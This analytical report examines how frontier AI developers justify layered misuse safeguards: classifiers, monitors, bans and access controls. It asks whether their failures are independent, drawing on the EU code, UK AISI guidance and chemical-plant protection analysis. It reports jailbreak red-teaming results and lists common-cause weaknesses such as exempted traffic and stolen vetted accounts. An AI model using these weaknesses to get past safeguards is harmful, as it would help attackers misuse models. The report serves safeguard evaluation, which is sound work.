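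Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. Google DeepMind (2025) says it matches protections to the severity of the risk and applies some of them before a model reaches a critical level. To assess a model, the company identifies the risks, analyses the model's capabilities comprehensively and then makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

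A determination of acceptability is an overall judgement, much like OpenAI's finding of sufficiency. It makes clear that somebody has to accept the remaining risk, but doesn't by itself show how results from separate layers should affect the decision.

In outside testing, Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Google's and xAI's models but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about resistance to common techniques, but it does not show what the companies claim about their combined safeguards.

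The companies borrow from each other, so similarities between their frameworks are not independent support for one approach. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

In the table below, "not found" means the developer's published case contains no such result, although a withheld internal report might. "Not assessed" means the developer may or may not have published an answer.

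| | Anthropic, 2025–26 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers named | Refusals, classifiers, log review, bans, access controls | Refusals, two monitors, bans, planned trusted access | Refusals, activation and topical classifiers, reasoning monitor, account restrictions, trusted access | Not assessed |
| Results per layer | Classifiers blocked 99.7% of known-jailbreak examples; no miss rate found for bans or vetting | Refusals 87.9% and 96.9%; topical classifier 96.0%; reasoning monitor 83.8% | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks; monitor tiers tested together; no miss rate found for vetting | Not assessed |
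| Whole-stack test | Public challenge on an earlier system; four of 339 people who passed the first question answered all eight | Expert red-teaming; seven universal jailbreaks, all later fixed | Internal search found new jailbreaks; four outside teams found none that met the criteria | Not assessed; outside jailbreak costs exist for Gemini and Grok |
| Conditional miss rates | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not assessed |
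| Independence stated | No | No | As an aim, for biology only | Not assessed |
| Independence justified | No; tests classifiers together | No; tests model and monitors together | Separate training, but no measured correlation | Not assessed |
| Form of the conclusion | Written judgement about each route and the remaining risk | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Leadership's determination that safeguards are sufficient | Google DeepMind determines whether risk is acceptable; Meta and xAI not assessed |

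## What outside standards and reviewers ask for

OpenAI trains some of its layers separately so that they will not fail together, but it has published no measurement of whether this works. Outside standards put little pressure on developers to measure this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The standards encourage using several layers and often recommend testing them together, but a developer could follow most of this guidance without estimating how often two layers miss the same attack.

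### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a five-step process. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. Second, it lists the safeguards it plans to use, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers out of the system, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, with outsiders producing or checking some of it. Fourth, it plans how to repeat the assessment as new jailbreaks appear. Finally, it combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements. The institute sees value in sharing this justification with outside reviewers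 and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

The requirements in the first step apply to the safeguards as a whole. The institute's example requires them to prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. But the institute accepts red-teaming of "either all safeguards combined or individual components" as evidence. A developer that tests only the components will reach the last step with several separate results and have to decide how to combine them. The institute's summary of its principles recommends no particular way of doing this and does not mention independence. Its later safety case with Clymer and colleagues offers one method, based on the time attackers must spend.

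### Guidance from industry and from scientists

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, gives reasons for testing safeguards both individually and in combination. Tests of single layers find specific weaknesses earlier and more precisely. Tests of the combination show how the system will behave in realistic use, and can expose weaknesses in how components interact, even when each works correctly alone. The Forum also mentions that developers consider redundancy across measures.

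However, the Frontier Model Forum's report describes what its members do or might do, and doesn't require them to show that the layers are independent or even to test them together. The report calls the layers "complementary", and Forum guidance treats them as partly interchangeable, since a model that behaves more safely by itself might need fewer access restrictions. Removing restrictions on that basis is sound only if the remaining layers stop the attacks those restrictions would have stopped, so a developer would need to measure the overlap first.

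The Forum comes closest to the problem when it discusses residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to build models that account for individual layers, their combined effectiveness and the security of the surrounding systems. They can vary each assumption to see which change the result most. If the correlation between layers were one of those assumptions, varying it would show how much a sufficiency claim depends on it.

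The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a review of the science for policymakers, is more explicit about independence. It says that "multiple independent and overlapping layers" of defence may be advisable, so that if one fails, others still work. Its example is infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce risk although none is completely effective. Independence needs checking even when measures work in different ways, because someone who refuses a vaccine may also be less likely to wear a mask.

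A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that developers were adopting defence in depth, and stated that combining safeguards at different stages strengthens protection. The 2026 edition includes a Swiss cheese diagram, which Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes as showing that several layers can compensate for one another's flaws. These recommendations and observations leave open how a developer should establish that the layers' flaws do not overlap.

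### What the EU code requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further, because developers who sign it make commitments to a regulator. Signing is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code, in other ways, and enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

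Before putting a model on the market, a signatory has to decide whether each serious risk from the model, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Its safeguards must be sufficiently robust against deliberate attack, including jailbreaks. The more its decision depends on those safeguards, the more broadly and deeply it must test them. It also has to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

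The chapter does not require the safeguards to be independent of one another. It often uses the word "independent", but only to describe evaluators, oversight bodies and information. It defines an independent evaluator, who must have no financial or managerial dependence on the developer, but has no equivalent definition for layers. It also does not expressly require a test of all the layers together.

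Two provisions could still lead a regulator to the question. The first requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about whether attackers will get around safeguards or someone will deactivate them. If a developer does not know how its layers overlap, an adequate margin would have to cover the gap between the product rule's figure and the best single layer's miss rate. The second requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. That comparison concerns the safeguards' total effect, which separate test results can't establish without an explanation of how the safeguards combine.

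The chapter also directs readers to interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, so the AI Office could reasonably reject a justification that multiplied miss rates without evidence that the misses are independent. But this would depend on officials asking for that evidence.

### How chemical plants give credit for a barrier

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method used by chemical engineers, puts a value on each layer and counts a layer only if it is independent. An analyst takes one cause of an accident and one consequence at a time and calculates whether the barriers between them are enough. The method has spread since the chemical industry's safety centre published a book on it in 2001. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*, LOPA uses conservative rules to estimate and combine how often the cause occurs, how often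 each independent barrier fails and how severe the consequence would be.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × product of the credited barriers' failure probabilities

This is the product rule, but AIChE's *LOPA* limits it to barriers that meet three conditions. A barrier must be effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must be independent of the event that starts the accident and of the components of other barriers. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check that it works.

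Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's cooling fails once every ten years. A relief valve fails to open one time in 100, and an operator fails to respond to an alarm one time in ten. If an analyst credits both barriers, the estimate is one explosion every 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year). But if the cooling failed because of a faulty temperature sensor, and the alarm uses the same sensor, the analyst can't credit the alarm, and the estimate becomes one every 1,000 years.

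The analyst then compares the result with the company's limit for that kind of accident. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (Dowell, 2010) describes the method as a way to determine whether a particular scenario has enough independent layers and how much more protection it needs. An AI developer using the method would have to set such a limit, and most published misuse policies don't include one.

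### A classifier and the bans that follow from it

Suppose that 100 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon. The classifier misses 10 of them. The developer also bans 90 per cent of the users the classifier flags. If the developer gave both layers full credit, it would multiply 100 by 0.1 twice and expect one person a year to get through.

Under LOPA, the bans would earn no separate credit, because they depend on the classifier's flag, which is part of another barrier. Nobody bans the 10 people whom the classifier misses, so the estimate should be 10 people a year. The developer could also treat the classifier and the bans as one barrier and measure how well they work together against users who make many attempts. It would then count any benefit from early detection only once.

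A developer could count bans as an additional safeguard if they were based on separate evidence, such as an outside tip or suspicious payment records. If that evidence led the developer to ban three of the 10 people in time, seven would get through.

A ban may work against a long project but not against a single harmful answer. The consultancy Primatech makes the same point about industrial safeguards, which may qualify in one scenario but not in another. It warns that people often make mistakes when deciding which safeguards qualify.

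Which safeguards count also depends on the starting event. If an attacker begins with a stolen account that belongs to a vetted biologist, the identity check doesn't count, because the attacker has already got past it. If the scenario begins with a published jailbreak that defeats both refusal training and the classifiers, neither of those counts, and the case depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the weakness.

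Auditability may be the hardest condition for AI developers to meet. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* notes that even in the chemical industry, people often don't address it until someone has to carry out the audit. To audit bans as a safeguard, a reviewer would need records of how many known harmful users the bans failed to stop, which a count of banned accounts doesn't show.

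### Attackers adapt and valves do not

An engineer can estimate a relief valve's failure rate from the records of similar valves. The valve may corrode or stick, but it does not fail more often because somebody has studied it. A classifier's miss rate, however, depends on who is attacking and what they have learned. In experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a change of attack turned one of the strongest layers into one of the weaker ones. Each retrained classifier is also a new device with little operating history.

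The frequency of the starting event can also rise when a safeguard fails. Attackers may try more often once they hear that a jailbreak works, so the two numbers that LOPA multiplies, the frequency of the starting event and the probability that the safeguards fail, can rise together. In a reactor, by contrast, a broken relief valve does not make the cooling fail more often.

Physical separation is also weaker evidence of independence for software that interprets language. An inspector can confirm that two alarms have separate sensors, but two separately built classifiers can still miss the same hard requests, as Eckhardt and Lee's model implies. The industrial test would correctly deny credit to bans that depend on a classifier's flags, but it might wrongly give full credit to two such classifiers.

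LOPA is therefore more useful to AI developers as a rule about the burden of proof than as a source of numbers. A layer gets no credit until someone has shown what it adds in a particular scenario. When classifiers pass the test, developers should then investigate whether they miss the same misuse.

### What outside reviewers have seen

Outsiders have examined developers' safeguards either by attacking the systems, with the developer's help, or by judging written policies and arguments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* took the second approach, scoring twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It assessed the companies' commitments, so a high score would not show that any safeguard works.

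Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, considered the combined claims more directly. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so their claims of safety depended on safeguards. He concluded that the protections against misuse through the companies' own services "might be fine", but was more critical of their plans to prevent theft of the models. He was giving an informed outsider's opinion rather than reporting a test.

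| Reviewer | Access or material | What the reviewer assessed |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, on ChatGPT agent | The monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy text | Whether attackers could beat the model and monitors together |
| FAR.AI, on ChatGPT agent | 40 hours of testing over two weeks | The assembled system, and its reliance on one layer |
| Four private teams, on GPT-6 Astra | Feedback on which stage had blocked each attempt | Whether attackers could find a serious jailbreak |
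| SecureBio, on GPT-6 Astra | A version with safeguards | How often the system refused requests |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Twelve companies' policies | The companies' commitments |
| Stein-Perlman | The companies' claims about their models | Whether safeguards could support those claims |

The people who attacked the systems mostly faced several layers at once, so their results are more relevant than tests of one classifier. But testers can find a jailbreak, or fail to find one, without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. FAR.AI came closest to assessing the combined safeguards when it warned that monitoring could be a single point of failure. A search found no published review in which outsiders both attacked a developer's full set of safeguards and judged the developer's internal argument that they were sufficient.

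METR's review of another part of Anthropic's Risk Report shows that outsiders can judge a developer's reasoning and publish their disagreement. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggests going further by having outside experts write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. For layered safeguards, these experts could look for a plausible event that defeats several layers and ask the developer to show which layer would still work.

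The EU code could make such reviews more common. A signatory normally has to appoint outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already assessed as safe or no qualified evaluator is available. By contrast, the AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, about twice the two weeks FAR.AI spent testing. More time and access would help reviewers find hidden weaknesses, but would also take up more of the developer's staff time and increase the risk of a leak.

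### Testing the whole stack

Having skilled attackers test all the safeguards together gives the most direct evidence that they are sufficient as a whole, because the result includes any overlap or interaction between the layers.

But testers need many attempts to establish a very low success rate. If they make n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 gets through, the developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. If each took a skilled person an hour, that would be about a year and a half of full-time work. Many of the attempts would also resemble one another, so they would provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts.

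The result applies to those testers, that version and those conditions. It doesn't predict what a more skilled attacker would do, and an update to a classifier can make it outdated. The test may also have to leave out account bans, which Clymer and colleagues test separately in their safety case. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. This makes the test more cautious, but it still misses any technique that none of the testers thinks of.

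### Removing one layer at a time

A test of the whole stack does not show how much each layer contributes. To measure one layer's contribution, testers can switch it off and attack the stack again. The increase in successful attacks shows how much protection that layer adds to the others.

The results need careful reading when two layers duplicate each other. In this invented example, switching off either classifier alone makes no difference, but switching off both lets through twenty times as many attacks.

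| Layers in place | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| All layers | 1% |
| All except the input classifier | 1% |
| All except the output classifier | 1% |
| All except both classifiers | 20% |

If two layers block the same attacks, a developer that tests removing only one layer at a time might conclude that it could drop both. Testing the removal of pairs as well avoids this mistake but requires more tests. A five-layer stack has five versions with one layer missing and ten with two missing. Attackers need time to adapt to each version, because replaying prompts designed for the full stack would underestimate what they could do against a weaker one.

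These tests also require the developer to run a dangerous model with some of its protections off, so they need secure facilities and carefully chosen staff. The EU code already provides for outside evaluators to use the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Comparing that version with the public one measures the combined effect of all the layers, but measuring what each layer contributes requires testing versions with only some of them removed.

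### Following the attempts that get through

Conditional miss rates show directly whether a developer can multiply the layers' ordinary rates. But joint failures are rare in a good system, so the sample can be very small. If the first layer misses 1 per cent of attempts, testers need about 10,000 attempts to collect 100 misses. If the second layer misses 10 of those 100, its true conditional miss rate is probably between 5 and 18 per cent. Testing a third layer with similar precision would take about 100,000 attempts, because testers would need 100 that get past both earlier layers.

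Developers can reduce this cost by starting with jailbreaks testers have already found and running them through the later layers. Anthropic planned such a test for its log review, and OpenAI could do the same with the prompts its models failed to refuse. The result would be informative about known techniques but would not show how an attacker would adapt after meeting the second layer. It could also be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the collection contained unusually many or few hard cases.

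Ordinary customer traffic is a poor source of conditional miss rates, because a harmful conversation that gets past every layer looks harmless in the records. A developer could instead have trusted testers send known harmful requests from accounts that the enforcement staff do not recognise. Because it would know that each request was harmful, it could check whether any later layer responded. The test could also measure how long an undetected account stays active, which published evaluations leave out.

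### Listing what could defeat several layers

Some joint failures are too rare to find by testing requests. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a 1961 accident in which a hydrogen bomb fell from an aircraft that broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The fall disengaged one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and the break-up made two others ineffective. If each mechanism had a one-in-100 chance of failing, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product rule would have put the chance of all four failing at one in 100 million. After the accident had disabled three, the chance would have been one in 100.

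The paper uses the accident to argue for multiple independent and redundant layers. A fifth mechanism would have added nothing if it had also failed when the aircraft broke up, so engineers had to ask which single events could disable several mechanisms. AI developers can list the events that could do the same to their safeguards.

| Possible common cause | Layers it could weaken | One way to check |
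|---|---|---|
| A setting that exempts some traffic | Classifiers and log review | Send test requests through every product and platform |
| A gap in the definition of harm | Refusal training, classifiers and human review | Have outside experts write tests without seeing the definition |
| Similar underlying models | Refusal training, classifiers and log review | Run successful jailbreaks through a check built on a different model |
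| A stolen vetted account | Identity checks and restrictions on dangerous help | Simulate a theft and time the response |

Making the list takes little work compared with months of red-teaming, and it can cover platforms that a normal test would miss. Anthropic might have found the gap on its contractor platforms this way if it had asked where a single setting could turn off both blocking and logging. Developers can also add entries from past incidents. After a serious incident, signatories to the EU code must investigate the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and report patterns of relevant near misses.

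However, a list doesn't give the probability of the events on it. It can also create false confidence, since nobody can prove that it is complete. It works best alongside the other tests. If a whole-stack test finds a joint failure that no entry explains, the developer learns that the list is incomplete.

### How much can developers publish?

All this evidence could help attackers. A conditional miss rate might show that the second layer rarely catches what the first misses, and an attacker could use a list of common causes of failure to choose which setting or account to target. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold these details, but withholding them can also hide a weak argument.

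Under the EU code, a developer gives the regulator, the AI Office, its full report on a model, except for anything national security law requires the developer to remove. Where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk, the developer publishes a summary without commercially sensitive details or information that would weaken the safeguards. When outside evaluators study a model after its release, the developer can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

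A summary could include useful figures without explaining how any attack worked. For example, the developer could publish how many successful jailbreaks it ran through its later layers and what share those layers stopped. An outside reviewer with access to the prompts could confirm the figures and state whether the testers had adapted their attacks.
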